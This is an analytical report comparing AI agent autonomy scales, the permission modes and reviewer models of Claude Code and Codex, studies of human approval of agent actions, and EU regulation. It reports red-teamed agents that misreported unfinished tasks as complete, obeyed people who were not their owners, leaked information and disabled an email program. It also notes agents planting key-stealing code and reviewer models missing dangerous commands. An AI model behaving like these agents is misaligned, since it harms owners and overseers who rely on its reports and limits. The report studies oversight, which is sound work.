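The five user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues form one of several scales. Most of the others also use the word "autonomy" and number their levels up to 4 or 5, but they rank different things, so the same agent can be near the bottom of one scale and at the top of another.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023), a paper about measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence. The scale ranks the roles people give AI. Level 0 involves no AI. At Levels 1 to 5, AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and finally a fully autonomous agent.

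*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (Mitchell et al., 2025) instead bases its five levels on how much the model controls the software. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the output selects between branches that a programmer wrote. At the third, it determines how to call a function, and at the fourth, whether the program continues for another step. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code.

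Two scales adapt the SAE driving levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale runs from A.0, for a system that acts only on the instructions of its principal (usually the person or group it works for), to A.5, for one that performs every task without oversight. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) ranks how far an agent can make decisions independently of a human teammate. Mirsky's aim was to work out when a machine should refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to step into traffic.

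Reavis (2026), head of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, offered the most recent of the five scales as a draft for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Its six levels depend mainly on what a person approves. The person approves every action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2. At Level 3 the person sets boundaries, such as expenses up to $1,000, and the agent asks only when it reaches them. At Level 4 people watch for problems, and at Level 5 the agent can set its own goals.

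Now take a coding agent that can write and run any program, but must show its user each command and wait for approval.

| Scale | Levels | What rises with the level | Where the coding agent fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 0–5 | The AI's role in the work | 2 or 3 |
| Mitchell and colleagues | 0–4 | The model's control over the program | 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.0–A.5 | How much the system does without its principal | A.2 |
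| Mirsky | L0–L5 | The agent's freedom to decide without its teammate | L1 |
| Reavis | 0–5 | How broadly a person authorises actions | 1 |

Reavis uses almost exactly this agent as an example of Level 1. The other entries are the closest fit to each definition. The agent is at Level 1 for Reavis because the user decides on every command, and at Level 4 for Mitchell and colleagues because the model writes the code that runs. A manager planning staff time needs to know that somebody must approve each command. The security team needs to know that the agent can produce any program, since a tired user may approve one without understanding it.

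### The same words at different levels

The scales also use the same words for different arrangements. Morris and colleagues name each level after the AI's role, so "consultant" is Level 2 and "collaborator" is Level 3. Feng and colleagues name each level after the user's role, so "collaborator" is Level 2 and "consultant" is Level 3. The order reverses because a consultant has less say than a collaborator. The user makes most of the decisions when the AI is the consultant, and the AI makes most of them when the user is the consultant.

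Suppose an office allows agents "up to consultant level". A supplier using Morris and colleagues' scale would deliver an agent that helps when someone calls on it, while one using Feng and colleagues' scale could deliver an agent that plans and carries out most of the work and asks for advice along the way. The second agent is closer to Level 4 on Morris and colleagues' scale, where the AI leads and the person gives guidance.

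"Full autonomy" is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing it, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system is tightly contained and robustly aligned, and Reavis considers it unsuitable for businesses today. These objections don't all cover the same agents. Reavis means an agent that sets its own goals, while the top level for Mitchell and colleagues covers any agent that writes and runs new code, including agents many businesses already use.

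Converting between two scales can be hard even for people who know both well. Staufer and colleagues required products in their survey to reach at least grade A.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, where a system performs most tasks independently but relies on its principal for critical decisions. They treated this as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' Level 2, where the user and the agent share the planning and the work. A system that does most of the work alone sounds more like Level 3 or 4. Ordinary ChatGPT is rated at Levels 1 to 2 on the AI Agent Index, the website with the full ratings. It met the survey's requirement under this conversion, but might have failed a stricter reading of A.3.

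### Agents that could not tell when to hand over

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) applied Mirsky's scale to agents much like the office agent, but with far fewer restrictions. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with email, a Discord chat account and unrestricted use of the command line. The agents could also edit their own instructions.

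Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents fail. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, or reported a task as complete when it was not. One agent was supposed to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email program instead, without properly checking that the information was gone.

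Shapira and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to operate at Mirsky's L2. They could send emails, run commands and manage files by themselves, but they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. L3 requires an agent to notice such cases and hand over control, not just get stuck and wait. Mirsky co-wrote the paper, so the rating is good evidence of what the scale means, but not of whether outsiders would apply it the same way.

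Much of the same work would probably rank higher on Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on user involvement. Nobody had to approve the agents' commands. The agents answered routine emails alone and referred suspicious ones to their owners, which is roughly Level 4, where the user is an approver. Other parts of their work fit lower levels, because people started most of the agents' actions and helped a lot with setting up email, and the agents often asked for detailed instructions even after being told to act alone. They had permission to work at Level 5 but rarely did.

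The ratings differ because Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to know when to hand over, whereas Feng and colleagues' levels describe when the user takes part. An agent that fails to notice a problem does not ask for help. This failure keeps it at L2 on Mirsky's scale but also reduces user involvement, which suggests a higher level on Feng and colleagues' scale.

This matters if someone ties safeguards to the number. A rule requiring close monitoring from L3 upwards would exempt the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which are rated L2, but would cover an agent that stopped and asked at the right moments. Mirsky did not propose such a rule, and the L2 rating is a reason to supervise these agents more closely.

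The rating also depends on how reliable a handover has to be. The agents sometimes referred a suspicious email to their owner, which resembles L3. Mirsky's definition does not set a minimum success rate, so one rater could accept an agent that hands over in 80% of the cases where it should, and another could require 99%.

### How the AI Agent Index rated products

On Feng and colleagues' scale, Staufer and colleagues placed chat products mostly at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. Business platforms were at Levels 1 to 2 while a person designed an agent, and often at 3 to 5 once that agent was running. Individual products often received a range:

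| Product | Levels | Raters' reason |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | 2–4 | The user can take over (2), and the agent can ask for feedback (3) but sometimes continues without it (4) |
| Claude Code | 1–4 | It resembles a chatbot in one mode and takes many steps without approval in another |
| Comet | 4–5 | The raters never saw it ask for approval, so they could not tell which level applied |
| Breeze | 1–3, then 5 | A person designs the agent, and automatic triggers then start it |

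These ranges mean different things. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the level depends on the mode the user selects. In the *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the range describes what can happen during a single task. In the *Comet* entry, it reflects the raters' uncertainty. A buyer who saw only "2–4" and "4–5" would not know that the first product's level varies while the second's may not.

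Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but users can let agents run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues rated platforms by the most capable agent a customer could readily set up, so most Breeze customers may not use it at Level 5.

Feng and colleagues require a Level 5 agent to have an emergency off switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop agents on four products, including Breeze. Breeze may have a switch that isn't publicly documented. If it doesn't, the scale has no level for an agent that its user can watch but not stop.

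The ratings were still useful for comparing groups of products. The AI Agent Index (2025) counts 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", of which only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Staufer and colleagues could not have shown this without some way of grouping products by autonomy. An error of one level in a few ratings would probably not change the conclusion much.

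### Scoring autonomy from code

Public documents may be vague about when an agent asks its user, whereas its code often contains a setting for it. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Peter Cihon and colleagues scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for AI agents. They gave each application a lower, middle or higher score on five attributes:

- **Actions:** from conversation only to running any code
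- **Environment:** from limited internet access, memory and computing power to open access to the internet and the local machine
- **Orchestration:** from a fixed sequence of interactions between agents to one with no set end
- **Human involvement:** from consulting the user at every step to never consulting the user
- **Observability:** from dashboards or explanations for users to no logs at all

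The first two attributes describe the agent's possible impact and the other three describe oversight. For human involvement, the raters looked for an AutoGen setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". They gave "always" a lower score, "never" a higher one, and "terminate" or a mixture of settings a middle one.

Eight of the ten applications scored higher on actions, and seven scored higher on human involvement because they never consulted the user. A single total would have hidden some important differences. GPT-Academic could run any code with open access to its surroundings but always consulted its user, while AutoTx had a narrower set of actions and a more protected environment but never consulted its user. Which one is more autonomous depends on whether impact or oversight matters more.

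The method works less well for applications made up of several agents. Cihon and colleagues describe both Dream Team and GraphRAG as having one sub-agent that involves a person and others that don't. By their own rule, this mixture should get a middle score, but the final scores for human involvement are "higher" for Dream Team and "lower" for GraphRAG. The raters may have known something about the two applications that the description leaves out, but a reader can't reconstruct the scores from the description alone.

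The code that runs an agent also does not show how often the agent asks for approval or what it asks about. Cihon and colleagues wonder whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions require approval. The code also reveals little about how the model behaves in unexpected situations.

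The method is practical to use on many open-source applications, but 23 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed were fully closed source. An outside rater would need the developer's cooperation to score those.

### Whether raters agree

Three researchers scored the AutoGen applications, and Cihon and colleagues measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa. If *P* is the share of pairs of ratings that agree and *E* is the share that would agree by chance, then

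κ = (*P* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. The overall figure was 0.64, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial, but it varied between attributes:

| Attribute | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Orchestration | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 0.65 |
| Environment | 0.60 |
| Observability | 0.47 |
| Actions | 0.30 |

The low figure for actions looks worrying, because it seems easier to establish what an agent can do than how well people can monitor it. Cihon and colleagues attribute it to custom tools and additional frameworks, which can let an agent do things that are not apparent from AutoGen's own settings.

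The lower kappa for actions may partly reflect how kappa corrects for chance agreement. Eight applications ended up with a higher score for actions and two with a middle score. If the raters used the scores in those proportions, they would agree by chance 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a kappa of 0.30 would mean that they agreed about 78% of the time overall. The same calculation for human involvement gives about 84%. The raters agreed less about actions, but the gap between 0.30 and 0.65 probably exaggerates the difference. With only ten applications, a few disputed scores could also change these figures a lot.

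High agreement among raters would not prove that the scores measure autonomy well, because three people who check the same setting should get the same answer even if that setting has little effect on what the agent does. Agreement may also be harder to reach on a scale like Mirsky's, where raters must judge whether an agent can identify its own limits.

Staufer and colleagues had a second person review every entry in their survey, and reported discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. This error check does not measure how often two people would independently choose the same level. A reviewer may be inclined to accept an existing rating, and the 1,350 fields include easy ones such as a product's name and price. Reavis's list of questions that the Cloud Security Alliance's draft leaves open includes how to audit a level and what evidence would count.

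### The case for profiles, and the trouble with using them

A profile gives an agent several ratings instead of one. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

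AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general language model from 2024. AlphaGo can affect only a simulated board, while Claude can operate a computer and work in many fields.

Each rating can also point to a different safeguard. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's view, more autonomy calls for closer monitoring, and more efficacy calls for stronger protection against harm. Complex goals make it harder to check whether the agent is doing what people want. An agent's generality helps show whether rules for a single sector are enough. They might be for a Waymo car, but a general-purpose agent could cause problems in several sectors at once.

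The main objection to profiles is that they are harder to act on than a single level. Four ratings with six grades each allow 6⁴ = 1,296 profiles, and nobody could write a separate rule for each. A single level is easy to turn into rules that staff could learn in minutes. Reavis suggests that a business owner could authorise a Level 1 system, while Level 4 would need senior executives to accept the risk. A Level 1 system might be reviewed once a year and a Level 4 system once a week.

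Reavis recognises that one system may deserve Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others, and asks how to allow this "without making the framework unwieldy". One suggestion is a grid that combines the level with what the agent can do. For payments, the grid would require approval of every transaction at Level 1, limits on each batch at Level 2, and limits on amounts and suppliers at Level 3. This is a profile with two entries, which an office could use without much training.

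Larger profiles can also be practical if each grade has a threshold. An office could require executive approval for any agent with an autonomy or efficacy grade of 4 or more, whatever its other grades. It would then need only two checks instead of 1,296 rules. But thresholds ignore combinations of grades, so the unsupervised calculator would need executive approval because of its autonomy, even though it can do almost nothing.

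Researchers also disagree about what belongs in a profile. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and temporal coherence (staying consistent over time). Their list overlaps with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions, but it omits generality and adds learning. If two suppliers used different lists, a buyer could compare their agents only on the dimensions that both lists include.

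A single score in a profile can hide as much as a single overall level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy by how much it can change and whether its environment is simulated, reached through people, or physical. A robot capable of a few minor physical actions, an adviser with substantial influence over people's decisions, and an agent with complete control of a simulation all score 3. Someone deciding whether an agent needs a physical barrier would have to know which of the three it was.

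## Claude Code and Codex: permission decided for each action

A profile still gives the whole agent one score on each dimension. Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, determine permission for each action instead. Users mostly see a short menu of permission modes, which looks like an autonomy scale without numbers. The modes determine which actions need approval and from whom.

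### Six modes that don't form a ladder

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes for Claude Code:

| Mode | What Claude can do without asking the user | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | Sensitive work |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, run common file commands | Code the user will check afterwards |
| Plan | Read files, run commands that a reviewer model approves | Exploring before any changes |
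| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a reviewer model | Long tasks |
| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance | Unattended scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines |

Manual, accept edits, auto and bypass modes each let Claude do more without asking the user than the one before. The other two modes, plan and don't-ask, have no clear place in that order. In plan mode, Claude can run some commands that would need approval in Manual mode, but it normally can't edit the project's code until the user accepts its plan. In don't-ask mode, Claude never waits for approval, because Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need it. Don't-ask would therefore rank at the top with bypass by how rarely Claude consults the user, but near the bottom by what Claude can do.

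Even the order of the other four can reverse for a particular user, because users can write rules that allow certain commands, forbid them, or make Claude ask first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules were very broad, with 5% allowing every command and another 43% allowing any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad.

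In Manual mode, Claude can run those programs without asking. Auto mode suspends the broad rules and sends the programs to the reviewer model. For these users, switching from Manual to auto puts more of Claude's actions under review, even though auto seems like the more autonomous mode.

### The route an action takes

According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, each action in auto mode goes through the same sequence:

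1. Claude Code checks the user's rules. With some exceptions, a matching rule allows the action, refuses it or puts it to the user.
2. If no rule matches, Claude can read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from a few protected locations.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer model.
4. If the reviewer model blocks an action, Claude learns why and can try another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

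If the office agent described earlier ran in this mode, its five actions would take different routes:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read the spending files | Nobody |
| Edit the draft report | Nobody, if it is in the working folder |
| Run a script that totals the spending | The reviewer model |
| Email the report to the team | The user, if the office has written a rule to ask; otherwise the reviewer model |
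| Pay the overdue invoice | The same as for the email |

The last two rows depend on the office's rules, so the mode's name reveals little about them. Also, the prompt goes to the person running the session, so if the manager in charge of the budget has to approve payments, the office needs another step, perhaps in the payment tool itself.

Several parties therefore share the decision. Anthropic chooses the starting mode and what the reviewer model blocks by default, such as changes to live systems and mass deletion of cloud data. A company's administrators can change the starting mode or turn off auto mode. Users can pick a mode, write rules and interrupt Claude. The software around the model enforces those rules. Asking Claude to be careful affects what it tries to do, but Anthropic warns that this does not change what Claude Code allows.

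A user's remarks in the conversation can still affect the reviewer model's decisions. If a user tells Claude "don't push", the reviewer model blocks it from uploading its changes until the user lifts the restriction. Anthropic warns that this restriction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends that users who need a guarantee set a rule. Users can also approve an action the reviewer model has blocked, but they have to be specific. To let Claude overwrite a shared version history, for example, they have to name the branch. An agent's autonomy can therefore change during a session while the status bar shows the same mode.

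### Reach and approval as separate settings

Codex separates two things that Claude Code's menu combines. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that the sandbox limits what Codex can reach, including which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. The approval policy decides when Codex must ask to go beyond those limits. A third setting decides whether those requests go to the user or to a reviewer model. These are some of the combinations:

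| Sandbox | Approval requests | What Codex can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Go to the user | Read files, and ask before doing more |
| Read-only | Never made | Only read files |
| Project folder | Go to the user | Read, edit and run commands in the folder, and ask before going outside it or online |
| Project folder | Go to a reviewer model | The same, but a model answers the requests |
| None | Never made | Anything, without asking |

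The second and last combinations don't involve the user at all. A scale based on user involvement would therefore give them the same level, even though the second can't change any files and the last can do anything the user's computer allows.

The third and fourth combinations have the same limits and require approval for the same actions. They differ only in who answers the requests, which is why OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Similarly, an SAE driving level determines who must respond when the vehicle reaches the edge of its operational design domain.

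Some actions have a fixed approver, whatever setting the user chooses. Even with a reviewer model switched on, Codex asks the user before it controls a desktop application. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that Codex always needs approval for connected tool actions that the tool labels destructive. Like Claude Code, Codex can therefore treat two actions differently within one mode.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) presents the file and network limits as controlled by users. In a company, administrators may narrow users' choices. OpenAI (2026) reported that it had removed its own employees' option of using Codex without a sandbox. Codex could look at proposed code changes without asking, needed approval to visit unfamiliar websites, and could never visit a certain text-sharing site. Employees couldn't override these requirements.

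The products also respond differently when the reviewer model repeatedly blocks actions. Claude Code asks the user or, in an unattended run, refuses the action and lets Claude continue with other work. Codex interrupts its current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. All three responses are fallbacks in SAE's sense, and a buyer would have to read the documentation to find out which one applies.

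### The defaults at the end of 2026

Claude Code and Codex have different default settings. Codex normally starts with access to the project folder but not the internet, and it sends permission requests to the user. According to OpenAI's documentation from September, the reviewer model and full access appear in the desktop app's menu only after the user enables them in the settings.

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team plans on August 14, and by late November it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Users and companies can choose another starting mode. Unattended runs start in Manual, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health data. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude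 apps.

With default settings, a command that needs the internet goes to a person in Codex and usually to a model in Claude Code. GitHub's coding agent, Copilot, has an "assisted" mode in which a model approves clearly safe requests and sends all others to the user (GitHub, 2026). All three products use a reviewer model, but Claude Code and Codex more often have the agent look for another way before asking the user, so a doubtful request is much more likely to reach a person in Copilot.

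Vendors can also remove modes. Codex once had an approval policy called "untrusted", which made it ask before running any command outside a trusted set, but Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has removed it. An office policy that required "untrusted" mode would now need rewriting, while one that required a person to approve every command outside a given list would still make sense.

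### Which level does Codex have?

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, published a snapshot of how Codex's reviewer model was working inside OpenAI in April. It follows 10,000 actions:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- 720 went beyond it, so they went to the reviewer model.
- The reviewer model approved 713 of those and denied 7.
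- After the 7 denials, Codex found a safer alternative in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

The user therefore had to decide on about 3 of every 10,000 actions. If the requests had gone to the user instead, they would have interrupted the user 720 times, or 240 times as often. Trębacz and colleagues give a more general figure of about 200 times.

It's not obvious which autonomy level this agent has. On the scale of five user roles, Codex could still stop and ask, which suggests that its user was an approver (Level 4) and not an observer (Level 5). The same 10,000 actions would look like this under different settings:

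| Setting | Approval requests to the user | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| User answers requests | 720 | 4 |
| Reviewer model answers requests | 3 | 4 |
| Full access, no requests | 0 | 5 |

The level changes when the number of requests drops from 3 to 0, but not when it drops from 720 to 3. The larger drop matters far more to someone deciding whether they can leave their desk.

Reavis's scale fits Codex a little better. At Level 3, a person sets boundaries and the agent asks when it reaches them, which describes Codex well if the user answers the requests. If a model answers almost all of them instead, Codex moves towards Level 4, where people watch for problems, but doesn't fully reach it because it still occasionally asks the user.

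Rating every action separately and then summarising the ratings doesn't help either. Averages are unreliable for ordinal levels, as explained earlier. The median action is one that Codex takes freely in all three settings, because at least 92.8% of the actions need no approval in each. The counts are more informative. Nobody reviewed 92.8% of the actions, a model decided on 7.17%, and the user decided on 0.03%.

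OpenAI labels the snapshot as illustrative and says the ratios depend on the work, the environment and the sandbox. Differences between sandboxes make counts of approvals hard to compare. Suppose an office widened the sandbox so that 600 of the 720 reviewed actions fell inside it. Only 120 would then need review. The agent would be doing the same things with fewer checks, but a manager might conclude that it had become more cautious. Widening the sandbox may be sensible for routine actions, and OpenAI recommends adjusting it if too many of them need review. The 9,280 unreviewed actions were within the limits that someone had set, but they were not necessarily harmless.

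### Autonomy in use

Permission settings show what an agent may do without approval. In a February 2026 usage study, Anthropic tried to measure what agents actually do. It had Claude score nearly a million individual tool calls by customers' agents, rating risk and autonomy each out of 10. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions.

The scores show how much autonomy varies between actions. The table gives the averages for some of the groups that Anthropic picked out as extreme:

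| What the agents were doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system was running properly | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |

All the agents used Anthropic's models, but those in the first two rows worked largely by themselves, while those in the last two mostly followed explicit instructions. These are selected examples, so they don't show that people always give risky agents little autonomy. The riskiest group, which planted hidden code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Many such cases were probably security tests, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

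A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. One reason may be that approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none.

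Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approval more often but also interrupted it more. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but Anthropic couldn't observe whether people were watching between interruptions.

The growth in the longest turns described earlier concerns only one turn in a thousand. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when Claude Code's user base was growing fast and people were returning from holidays to more narrowly defined work. Among Anthropic's own staff, however, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff at an AI company may be unusually good at choosing work for an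 agent and correcting the agent.

These patterns led Anthropic to its view that the model, the user and the product jointly determine an agent's autonomy. Its change of default six months later shows the product's effect. Someone who had never changed the settings could start a session on August 13 in which they approved commands themselves, and another a few days later in which a model approved them, even if the agent's model was the same in both. Auto mode also encourages Claude to ask fewer clarifying questions, so the product changes how the model behaves.

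The study has other limits. It covers one company's models from late 2025 to early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. Because of privacy rules, the researchers couldn't check Claude's classifications by hand against the underlying data. They also couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed an agent's work later.

The change of default makes the approval figures hard to update. When Anthropic collected them, users had to do something to stop the prompts, so automatic approval was some evidence of trust. Now the prompts are mostly off from the start, so a much higher figure might only mean that people kept the default settings. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026, still before the change, Anthropic examined whether people without coding experience could direct the agent through complex work. The August announcement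 has more recent data on permissions, with 25% of interactive sessions starting in bypass mode, which has almost no checks.

### How many dangerous commands people stopped

In February, Anthropic advised against rules requiring people to approve every action, arguing that they would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells one of the agents these rules would affect, so its advice needs stronger evidence than usage patterns. In August, it published an experiment that tested approval directly.

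A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's answer, and Anthropic compared the answers with the reviewer model's decisions on the same commands.

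The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the reviewer model blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often they disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer model blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer model allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the model and a person would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the model alone. The testers approved 110 of the 116 commands that the model missed, so they added little as a backup here.

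The testers also got worse during a session, stopping about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The reviewer model's rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits the usual explanation that people stop reading when nearly every prompt is harmless, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they approved roughly five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

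The testers may have performed worse than ordinary users would, because they were not working on their own projects and would have lost nothing if a file was deleted. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment also doesn't show how people would do if they had been told to look out for dangerous commands or were responsible for the system at risk. With a gap of 75 percentage points, the reviewer model would probably still do better than a typical user, but the gap could be a different size in other workplaces.

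The 89% figure also needs care, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and real mistakes can be subtler. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the reviewer model of the time missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what Claude's user had authorised. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions planted by attackers.

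Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own modes. Anthropic recommends Manual mode for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous tasks.

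### Approval rates for prompts and plans

Anthropic found that users reject only 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many people approve them by reflex. But the rate is weak evidence on its own, since most of the requests are probably harmless and should be approved. OpenAI's reviewer model approved 99% of requests in the April snapshot, and fatigue wouldn't explain that rate. A test of whether an approver is paying attention has to include requests that should be refused, as the experiment did.

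Users treat plans differently from permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of that difference must arise because a plan involves choices that people can reasonably dislike, such as which part of a program to rewrite, whereas a prompt may only be for running a standard test. A rejection therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the user prevented an accident, but the rate does show that users read at least some of the plans.

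People can also check an agent's results carefully but pay little attention to its actions. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding agent users. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. The finished code may not show what the agent did along the way, such as which files it read or what it sent over the internet.

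Several autonomy scales use the label "a human approves" to mark a low or moderate level. These results weaken that label, because people in the experiment stopped dangerous actions about one time in seven. The label identifies who has the authority to refuse and may help settle who is responsible afterwards, but it doesn't show how likely that person is to stop a dangerous action.

They also raise doubts about the order of the levels. On Reavis's scale, a person approves every action at Level 1 and a whole plan at Level 2, so the Level 2 agent counts as more autonomous. If people approve actions without reading them but do read plans, the Level 2 agent may get more human judgement than the Level 1 agent. It would still need something to check individual commands, because a sensible plan can go wrong in a step it doesn't mention.

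### Where Anthropic still recommends a person

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. The testers in the experiment did badly at reviewing actions, but they faced a stream of prompts with nothing at stake. Anthropic likely recommends human review here because an engineer about to change a live database knows the command matters and may understand the database better than any model does. Anthropic had earlier called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already reviews every action carefully.

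The experiment didn't test that engineer, so the recommendation relies more on judgement than on data. It is a reasonable precaution when a mistake could do serious damage and a review takes only a few minutes.

Claude Code lets a team follow the advice without returning to Manual mode. By default, the reviewer model in auto mode blocks deployments to live systems unless the user has clearly authorised them. A team can also write a rule that always requires a person to approve its deployment command, while the reviewer model continues to handle routine commands. This replaces hundreds of mostly unimportant prompts with a few important ones. Given how the testers did even with their first prompts, the team would also be wise to have Claude explain what the command will change, as it does in a plan, before a person decides whether to approve it.

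## What regulators' rules and guidance for AI agents do with levels

A company that uses Claude Code or Codex can choose which actions need a person's approval, but laws and regulators' guidance limit that choice. Most of these laws and guidance documents mention autonomy, and they use it in three ways. None of the examples in the table makes a duty depend on a numbered level, whereas US crash-reporting rules for cars do.

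| How the text treats autonomy | Examples | What the outcome depends on |
|---|---|---|
| As a category that triggers duties | EU and UK data protection law | Whether a person was meaningfully involved in a significant decision |
| As one factor in judging risk | EU AI Act, Singapore's framework, UK cyber security advice | The agent's purpose, tools and possible damage as well as its autonomy |
| As no defence | California's AB 316, UK financial regulation | Who developed or used the agent |

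### The EU AI Act mentions levels but has no scale

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but doesn't list the levels. The European Commission said in guidelines from February 2025 that the autonomy requirement excludes only systems designed to run entirely under manual control. A program that turns a person's input into a recommendation has enough autonomy to qualify, and so does every agent described so far.

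Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, disregard it and stop the system. The Act doesn't specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs, so two suppliers could choose different amounts for similar agents.

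Whether a system is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends mainly on its use, and recruitment is one of the listed uses. X0PA, a software company, sells recruitment agents but leaves shortlisting and final selection to people. An agent that ranked candidates in the EU would still be high-risk, even if a recruiter approved every shortlist. The Act exempts systems that only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, unless they profile people. This exemption is close to a test of autonomy because it depends on how much the system influences a human decision, but it has no levels.

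The Act's strictest approval rule applies to one kind of action, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. When a high-risk system does this, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, regardless of how autonomous the rest of the system is. There are exceptions for some police and border uses.

These rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. AIhub reports that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed meaningful enforcement until 2027–2028. The latest dates are December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

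### When data protection law requires a person

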